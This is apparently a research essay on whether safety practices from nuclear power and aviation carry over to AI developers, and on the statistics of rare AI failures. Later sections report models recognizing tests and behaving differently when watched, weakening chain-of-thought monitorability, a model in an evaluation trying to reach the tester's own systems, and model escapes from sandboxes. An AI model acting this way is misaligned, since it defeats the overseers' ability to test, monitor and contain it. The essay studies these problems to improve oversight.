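*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) is the most careful study of how nuclear power became safer. It examined 5,349 periods of operation at 47 American plants between 1976 and 1991 and estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage. Simple counts of outages can mislead, because a reactor that is already shut down can't have one. The study therefore allowed for how long each reactor had been running, how recently it had refuelled and how long its previous outage had lasted.

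Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991. The 95% confidence interval for the 49% fall runs from 44% to 54%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Regression to the mean is also implausible, at least for the average, because the researchers included every plant above a certain size that had started commercial operation before 1976, rather than choosing plants with bad records.

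Experience alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Plants usually improve as their staff learn, but the gains tend to shrink after the first decade. These plants began improving faster as they entered their second decade, when the reforms that followed the accident should have been taking effect.

David and colleagues also point out that risk fell most at the plants where it was initially highest, which the regulator and INPO had most reason to target. This is weaker evidence, since halving a high risk produces a larger drop than halving a low one. In percentage terms, their estimates imply that risk fell by an average of about 58% at the fifteen riskiest plants (one of which has no later data) and about 40% at the fifteen least risky. Regression to the mean could explain much of that difference. The researchers reject this explanation because the best plants stayed stable instead of getting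 worse, but a general improvement could have hidden those plants' drift back towards the average.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the reforms reduced outages, but it can't show which ones did. The regulator tightened its inspections and ordered better control rooms and training. The industry founded INPO, and by the end of 1980 every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. These changes reached all 47 plants within a few years.

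Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in tighter regulation. Someone could use the same data and almost the same date to credit INPO instead. Hausman's study of reactor sales largely avoids this problem because the sold and unsold reactors had the same regulator and all belonged to INPO.

It is also unclear how closely outages track the risk of a serious accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute calls operating performance and safety "inextricably linked", and points out that both improved over the same decades. But almost any two things that improve steadily over the same period will appear linked. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1990 study for the regulator by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, found that a plant's outage rate and hours of operation were unrelated to five indicators of safety,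 but that a utility's finances and its record of recognizing and correcting problems were related to safety.

A reactor can have a low outage risk and still have a serious flaw. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor next to the one that melted had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, even though it had the same valve flaw that contributed to the meltdown.

### INPO's inspections and the powers behind them

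A presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded INPO two months later. They had a selfish reason to take it seriously, since an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best. Rees refers to this motive in the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason for the utilities' commitment. Bhardwaj applies the idea to AI companies.

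The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in 2011. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and writing up their findings.

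INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because the insurer they jointly own charges well-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover. As of 2011, none had tried.

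INPO also had a regulator behind it. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, stresses that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. GAO found no evidence that the regulator was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the regulator had cut one type of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work.

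INPO and the regulator worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO's warnings helped persuade the regulator to shut the plant, and an INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the commission, this case convinced the industry that INPO had real power. Closing the plant also took more than three years and a government order.

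David and colleagues, however, found no significant fall in outage risk at either of Peach Bottom's reactors between the late 1970s and 1986–1991. The later period includes time before the executives left, so the comparison isn't a fair test of what their replacements achieved. But an account of INPO's influence over managers doesn't show that the reactors became safer.

### What isolates INPO's own effect

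Very little evidence settles what made aviation and nuclear power safer. Slides from a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and self-regulation with "significant performance improvement". They show that a typical plant's automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year in the 1980s to none, and that its output rose from 63% of the possible total to 91%. These gains are real, but the slides compare only before and after, so the regulator could use the same figures to claim the credit.

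One claim about INPO has weaker support than it first appears to. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT research from 1998 modelled INPO's effects and showed that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The research appears to be a master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer simulation of how information flows through INPO and connected it to an existing model of a utility. Such a simulation can show what would happen if INPO helped plants learn in the way the model assumes, but testing whether INPO did so would require comparing actual plants.

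Even information sharing was not unique to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how, after Three Mile Island, the regulator and the industry both expanded their efforts to spread lessons from operating experience.

INPO may well have noticed problems that the regulator missed. In 1993 a watchdog group compared INPO's confidential reports with the regulator's public ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that the group found operational problems that the regulator had apparently neither investigated nor made public. The comparison doesn't show how many accidents INPO prevented by finding them.

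Researchers may be able to get better evidence. INPO inspected plants on different dates, so they could check whether outages fell at plants after their first inspection, before they fell at plants still waiting for one. They could also compare American plants with foreign ones during the 1980s. Later comparisons would be less useful because the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989, spread similar peer reviews to other countries.

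The question has become more urgent. Camacho reports that the regulator's chair, Ho Nieh, credits INPO with making today's level of safety possible and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If INPO's success depended on the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken INPO as well as government oversight. The regulator could learn something about the effect by cutting inspections at some plants a year or two before others and comparing their records.

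### What AI proposals can borrow

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warnings prevent crashes into terrain | That type of crash became rarer, and did so earlier in a country that adopted the devices early | Strong |
| The reforms after Three Mile Island together reduced outages | David and colleagues' study of 47 plants | Moderate |
| Crew training improves teamwork | Studies of how crews behave after training | Moderate |
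| IATA's audits make airlines safer | Lower accident rates among airlines that chose to register | Weak |
| Confidential reporting reduces crashes | Individual hazards that reports exposed | Weak |
| INPO made nuclear plants safer by its own efforts | Industry trends, a simulation and the Peach Bottom case | Weak |

A weak rating doesn't mean the effect is small. The effects of institutions are harder to isolate in this kind of comparison, because airlines can install a device on one aircraft at a time, while an institution usually takes effect everywhere at once, just after a disaster and alongside several other reforms.

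Anyone who wants an "INPO for AI" should therefore say how much of the nuclear arrangement it would include. The evidence favours peer inspection combined with a regulator that could close plants, an insurer that charged more for bad grades, and a great deal of training paid for by utilities. There is very little evidence about peer inspection without those things. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in a presentation at CISAC, a research centre at Stanford.

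The commission likewise wanted the oil industry's version to supplement government oversight. It warned against relying on voluntary schemes, citing a programme that from 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks and that its regulator declared a failure in 2008. The case shows that an industry's common interest in avoiding disaster isn't always enough, but it doesn't prove that voluntary schemes usually fail, because the commission picked it for having failed.

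The founders of an AI inspection body could make its effect much easier to measure than INPO's. They could draw lots to decide which developers, or which teams within each developer, to inspect first. They could choose a narrow outcome in advance, such as how quickly teams fix known security flaws, and compare inspected teams with those still waiting.

The case for copying aviation's reporting system can rest on how easily reports reveal hazards, without relying on falling crash rates. One developer's report might reveal a flaw that others share. Supporters could judge the reporting system by how many reported flaws developers confirm and fix, and by whether other companies find the same flaws in their own AI systems. They should not promise a particular fall in serious accidents, because aviation provides no estimate of how much reporting reduces them.

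The best evidence from aviation supports something less ambitious than either institution. A developer could pick one type of failure, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, and install a safeguard that should affect only that type, on some systems before others. If those failures become rarer on the systems that get the safeguard first, while other types of failure continue as before, the developer will have good reason to credit the safeguard.

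## Judging whether a finding carries over to an AI developer

Even if researchers settled what made flying and nuclear power safer, AI developers would still need to know whether the same practices would work for them, because a finding that holds in one setting may not hold in another.

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright 2012) describes a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and supplied extra food for their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall. Bangladesh then copied the project. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in areas without it, even though carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

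Families in Bangladesh often gave the project's food to the child and passed the child's usual share to someone else. Many mothers also had little control over meals, because men did the shopping and, in some households, a mother-in-law ran the kitchen.

### Support factors

Cartwright, a philosopher of science, uses the term support factors for whatever else must be in place for a cause to work. In Tamil Nadu, one of them was that mothers decided what their children ate. The idea fits into a simple equation:

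*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* the practice, *a* the starting level and *W* the other influences on the outcome. The size of the practice's effect, *b*, depends on the support factors. A randomized trial measures the average of *b* among the organizations that took part, and there is no reason to expect the same average where the support factors differ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule letting anyone halt dangerous work prevents half of all incidents in teams whose members can recognize danger in time, and none in other teams. Suppose also that all teams would have the same number of incidents without the rule. If 80% of the teams on an aircraft carrier can recognize danger in time, the rule cuts incidents there by 40%. If only 10% of an AI developer's teams can, it cuts them by 5%. Even a very large trial on carriers could not measure the rule's effect at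 the developer.

Officials often advise people to look for evidence from places similar to their own. Cartwright calls this wasteful as well as vague, because an organization should want the best mix of support factors, not the study's mix. The AI developer in the example could get much more than 5% from the rule by training its staff to recognize danger.

### The extrapolator's circle

It is hard to check whether the support factors are present without already knowing how the practice would work in the new setting. Anyone who knew that would not need the evidence from carriers. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

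Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains Steel's way out using aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed the poisons to people to see which animal was the better guide, so they compared how each species breaks them down, where an important difference was likely to arise. Mice were extremely good at making the poisons harmless at one stage of the process, while rats and humans were not, so the rat was the better guide.

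An AI developer could test the right to halt work in a similar way. It could plant a fault in a training run, then check whether anyone noticed and whether the run stopped when somebody objected. That would test the steps most likely to fail, without waiting for an accident.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method helps much with policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had been exposed and some had developed liver cancer, so researchers were trying to explain something that had already happened. Policymakers have to predict the effect of something nobody has yet done in the new setting, and existing statistics may not show how people there would respond. Khosrowi suggests considering qualitative evidence as well. Interviews might show that engineers expect to lose a promotion if they halt an expensive run. The planted fault answers part of the objection,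 because it makes the first steps happen, but it can't show that halting more runs would prevent a catastrophe.

### Where high-reliability research began

The Berkeley researchers studied organizations with unusual advantages. Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021) notes that all three original cases were closely regulated and faced little direct market pressure. According to Dulac and colleagues, the organizations' technology was also stable and well understood. They quote two of the original researchers, La Porte and Consolini, who wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The work was also repetitive, and everyone on a flight deck can see within seconds whether a landing has gone well.

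The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when commanders could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, so safety rarely conflicted with other goals. Dulac and colleagues suspect that carriers are less safe in combat, but they found no statistics on this. One of their two examples, the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, was a cruiser, not a carrier.

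Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, writes that the project's founders had no interest in giving recommendations but hoped that managers and regulators might take up their ideas later. Roberts did suggest six actions for managers, but called them tentative. The founders kept the label "high reliability organization" for organizations that society does not allow to fail. They never counted NASA among these, and Roberts and a colleague explicitly excluded hospital emergency rooms.

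The board that investigated the Columbia disaster used high-reliability organizations as a benchmark and found that NASA fell short, according to *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (Boin and Schulman, 2008). NASA may well resemble an AI developer more than an aircraft carrier does. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had a little over 4,000 highly critical components and more than 3,000 waivers for them, which allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved. After two decades, engineers still did not fully understand why foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank.

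Most tests of high-reliability practices took place in hospitals, so an AI proposal that cites those tests depends on two transfers, from aircraft carriers to hospitals and from hospitals to AI developers. It is uncertain whether the practices reduced serious harm in hospitals. This could mean that the practices were never what made carriers reliable, or that they need some condition that carriers have and hospitals lack. An AI developer might lack it too.

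### How frontier developers differ

| Condition | Original high-reliability organizations | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Operating an established system | Research as well as operations |
| Technology | Well understood and slow to change | Poorly understood, with months between model generations |
| Regulation | Close | Newer and lighter |
| Competition | Little direct exposure | Strong |
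| Feedback | Fast, from frequently repeated operations | Fast for common faults, but slow or absent for the gravest ones |
| The hazard | Widely accepted | Disputed, even among experts |
| Undoing a mistake | Operators can often abort or shut down | A company cannot recall a model once its weights are public |
| Inspection | Equipment works the same way when inspectors are present | Models may behave differently when tested |

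A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it.

The list may be less damning than it looks. A condition that all the original organizations shared may have had nothing to do with their safety, in which case it isn't a support factor. For example, the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied performed well despite high turnover, though someone who had looked only at electric utilities and air traffic control might have thought stable teams and years of experience essential.

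Researchers disagree about how much regulators help high-reliability organizations to emerge. The Sustainable Minerals Institute cites the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who thinks that "aggressive, knowledgeable watchers" help, and Chassin and Loeb, who think regulators played only a modest part. Hausman's study of reactor sales suggests that competition may not prevent safe operation. But a reactor's owner loses money as soon as the reactor stops, while an AI developer may earn money from a dangerous model for months before anything goes wrong.

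The difference between research and operations seems more serious. The Sustainable Minerals Institute reports that high-reliability organizations introduce new methods only under very tight control, and cites two researchers who argue that these organizations do so only when the change makes them more reliable. An AI developer sells new capabilities, so following that rule strictly would make it a very different business.

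### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Kroll and colleagues hold that AI systems are not so new that established safety lessons no longer apply. This is convincing for ordinary human failures, such as a manager ignoring a warning in order to meet a launch date, which can happen whether the product is an airliner or a chatbot.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons does find the analogy helpful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while an AI model may do harm later, when people use it maliciously. Gibbons also quotes two other experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the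 public release of a powerful tool that others can use and improve.

That is a good reason to distrust any borrowed practice that depends on keeping the hazard in one place. It applies less to practices from nuclear power stations, because Gibbons's comparison is with weapons. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) also concentrates on matters such as non-proliferation and verification, which have little to do with how a company runs its own safety work.

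*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of these works list differences like those in the table, including the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the risks. Hatz argues that such comparisons are still useful because they supply concepts, provide warnings about policies that failed and make bold proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two fields to be closely alike.

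Hatz is right about those uses, but the defence does not cover a proposal that cites nuclear history as evidence that a practice will work. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires the cases to be much more similar.

Kroll and colleagues can therefore be right about some practices and Gibbons about others. Asking whether a particular practice depends on something that AI developers lack is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is too novel for safety science.

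### A short transfer test

Four questions can help to decide whether a practice will carry over:

1. By what steps did the practice reduce harm where it worked?
2. What else had to be in place at each step?
3. Does the AI developer have those things, or could it get them?
4. Might people respond to the practice in ways that stop it working?

The first three resemble mechanism mapping, a method that *External validity and policy adaptation* recommends for finding where a policy will fail in a new place and how to adapt it. The fourth comes from Steel's warning that a policy can change the conditions it relies on. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed two rice crops a year instead of one. Nearly everyone gained at first. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and hired fewer labourers, and poorer villagers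 lost wages.

**Independent selection of auditors** carries over fairly well. In Gujarat it was part of a package that made reports more accurate, probably because auditors no longer risked losing clients over bad results. Most of the differences in the table hardly matter here, because an auditor's wish to keep a client does not depend on how fast the technology changes or whether experts agree about the hazard. Cartwright notes more generally that very different things can play the same role in different places. An AI evaluator and a pollution auditor do very different work, but both may depend on the company being checked.

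The practice also needs enough qualified auditors, access to the model and measurements that a second team can repeat. The supply of auditors may be the weakest point. If only four firms were qualified and all hoped to sell other services to the developers, choosing among them by lottery would not make them independent. A regulator could check for this conflict of interest cheaply by asking each firm how much it earns from AI companies. Developers might also respond by hiring away the best evaluators or training models to do well on known tests. The practice is likely to make reports more honest, but an honest report could still be wrong if the model behaves differently when tested.

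**Learning from long operating experience** carries over much less well to an AI developer. In a nuclear plant, staff run the same equipment for years, small failures reveal weaknesses, and a lesson from one year still applies in the next. Learning this way requires a system that changes slowly, small failures that give warning of large ones, and mistakes the organization can survive.

These conditions only partly hold for an AI developer. People use a popular chatbot more times in a day than planes land on an aircraft carrier in ten years, so its developer can learn about common faults very quickly. But a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. If engineers needed two years to find and fix most of a model's serious faults, and the company released a new model every six months, the model would be four generations old by the time they finished.

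Small failures may not give enough warning either. The security measures that OpenAI added after the escape of July 2026 did not prevent another in September. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a model, unlike a worn valve, can search for new routes and so make old lessons less useful. And if a developer's worst mistake is to publish the weights of a dangerous model, it can't take them back after learning from the mistake.

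Some parts of an AI developer change more slowly than its models, such as the rules for who can access the weights and the procedure for shutting down a training run. The developer can build up experience with these much as a power station does. Anyone proposing to rely on operating experience should therefore specify which parts of the company will stay the same long enough to learn from.

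## Working out what tests and a clean record show about rare AI failures

A developer can measure common faults well by testing its own models and counting its own accidents, without having to transfer evidence from other settings such as aircraft carriers. If a chatbot gets one question in a hundred wrong, a few thousand questions will measure the rate fairly accurately. But a developer learns very slowly this way about failures that are rare or have never happened, which are the ones governance proposals are most meant to prevent.

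### The rule of three

Suppose a developer gives a model *n* test tasks and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so

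*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure turns up, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

Automated testing can run three million tests. But people send the leading chatbots billions of requests a day, so a model that fails once in a million would fail thousands of times a day. That may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for usable weapon recipes.

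The rule gives an even higher upper limit when applied to track records. If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk of one is about 14% per release. There may be good reasons to think the risk is far lower, but they would have to come from evidence other than the clean record.

### Highly reliable software

Engineers who write aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If engineers ran ten copies continuously, they would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

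Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can measure low or moderate reliability, but that any claim of extreme reliability depends on extrapolation or on arguments that no experiment can check.

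Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a period without failures. If that person starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have expected nearly that many before the test began.

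That earlier belief needs its own support. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds, including mathematical proofs and a good record with similar products, and found that each gives some support, but not enough. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12. An AI developer therefore can't replace borrowed evidence with its own tests. To make a strong claim about a rare failure, it needs good reasons from outside those tests, and research on safety practices in other industries is one of the few places to look.

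Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, so engineers can simulate far more hours of use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but say it makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test program correctly identifies failures. AI developers have the same problem when they use one model to judge millions of another model's answers. If the judge detects only half of the failures, a clean result on *n* answers supports an upper limit of 6/*n* on the failure rate, not 3/*n*. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that their work set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since how much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

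### Comparing developers with and without a practice

When accidents are rare, it is also hard to tell whether a safety practice works. Suppose two groups of developers run their models for the same number of hours, and only one group uses a practice that halves the accident rate. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real.

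Call the number of accidents *a* in the group without the practice and *b* in the group with it. The standard error of the logarithm of *a*/*b* is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and it has to be 2.8 standard errors above zero: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. Since *b* is half of *a*, the standard error is √(3/*a*), and therefore

*a* = 3 × (2.8 / 0.693)² ≈ 49

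The comparison requires about 49 accidents among developers without the practice and 25 among those with it. If the developers without it had two serious accidents a year between them, the study would last about 25 years. A practice that prevented a fifth of accidents would also be worth having, but detecting its effect would require about 355 accidents in the first group and 284 in the second. Researchers could not run such a study on catastrophes, and we should not want enough of them to happen to make it possible.

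### Where AI breaks the formulas

All these calculations are optimistic for AI, because they assume conditions that AI systems often don't meet.

One assumption is that the trials are independent. Suppose a program writes three million test prompts by rewording 1,000 situations 3,000 times each. If the model's failures depend only on the situation, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 330, not one in a million. But wording matters too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the true number of independent trials would lie between 1,000 and three million.

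A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. One, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Testing each request only once would miss most of those the model sometimes complies with.

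The rule of three also assumes that people will use the model as the testers did. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies only to the kind of use the tests represent, and that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. This is especially a problem for AI models, since customers keep finding new uses for them after release.

Attackers make the failure rate harder to estimate because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in ten million defeats a model's safeguards, three million random tests will probably miss it. But an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it or post it online. The failure rate then depends on how hard people search, so no fixed value of *p* describes it.

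Finally, developers keep changing their models. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Three million clean trials of last month's version provide rather little evidence about this month's, unless the developer can show that the change was too small to matter.

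### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects somebody to judge it, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and tasks, and asked in several ways which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

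These figures probably overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. But a model that hid its suspicions would score too low, and Li and colleagues could not check whether any did. The records of real use came from public sources, so they may differ from what a developer sees.

A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five behaved noticeably differently when they had reason to think they were being observed, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers altered the part of its internal activity associated with recognizing tests. The effect of recognizing a test seems to vary a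 good deal between models and tests.

The doubt alone can make a test unusable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Suppose, for example, that a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300,000 of three million clean trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. Even that limit may be too low, because the tests it failed to recognize may not resemble the situations where it would do harm.

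### Failures that nobody notices

Because tests have limits, a developer could also watch its models closely after release. A clean record is then good evidence only if the developer would have noticed failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

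UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026) reports that the institute also found models sometimes changing their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

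Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this will become harder as models become more intelligent. OpenAI based the prediction on two indirect measures that it calls imperfect: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes.

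A falling count of failures may only mean that monitors are missing more of them, as with incident reports in hospitals. Anyone who reports a clean record should therefore also report how many planted failures the monitors caught.

### Making rare failures easier to measure

Researchers have found ways to learn more from a limited number of tests. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration when counting failures. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

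The corrected estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000. The method needs access to the inside of the model, so an outside tester could use it only with the developer's help. It also measures the risk only for prompts that somebody has thought to try.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk from prompts that nobody has tried. They estimated the chance that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if the chance was tiny. They then looked at how quickly the worst chance grew as they tested more prompts. If *Q*(*n*) is the chance for the worst prompt in *n*, they found that

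log(−log *Q*(*n*)) ≈ *c* − *k* log *n*

where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In other words, every time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst chance shrinks by the same factor. In the invented example below, the developer has measured the first two rows. The exponent falls from 6 (one in 10⁶) to 4 (one in 10⁴), so the forecast keeps dividing it by 1.5.

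| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in its tests, yet the forecast predicts serious trouble after release. This is an advantage over the rule of three, which uses only the number of failures.

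Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They assumed that prompts after release would resemble the test prompts, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers.

Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues report that a forecast of this general kind accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on new requests. But Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' method on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor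 of about 60.

A change in how people use the models can't explain these errors, because the researchers in this experiment split a single collection of prompts at random. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the straight line may bend beyond the tested range, or that the tests may leave out some rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt. Drawing the line differently can't reveal a kind of prompt that the tests left out. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a forbidden request, a test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion requests after release would contain about a hundred.

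One proposal is to train models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. Nobody has shown that it works for the largest models or when attackers look for unexpected failures.

### Learning from precursors

Nuclear regulators study accident precursors, a kind of near miss, and AI has them too. UK AISI describes a model given a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate incident, in which the institute's test agents acted against real people, as one of several across the sector.

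The basic calculation is simple:

accidents per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's models try to escape their sandboxes 20 times in a year and the last safeguard stops every attempt. The developer can't conclude that the safeguard always works, because the upper limit on its failure rate after 20 clean trials is 14%, which would mean almost three escapes a year. Counting zero escapes in the year, without considering the number of attempts, gives about the same limit.

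Precursors become more useful if the developer can test the last safeguard separately. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the safeguard's failure rate falls to one in 1,000, or one escape every 50 years at 20 attempts a year. This assumes that the tests are as difficult as the real attempts, and that whatever lets a model reach the last safeguard doesn't also weaken it. It also leaves out accidents that happen in other ways.

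Precursors can also make it practical to compare safety practices. Researchers might wait decades for 49 accidents, but a large developer might record 49 attempted escapes in a few months. A fall in attempts is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents, because a practice that halves attempts may not halve catastrophes. Staff must also report attempts equally well in both groups.

### Reading a null result

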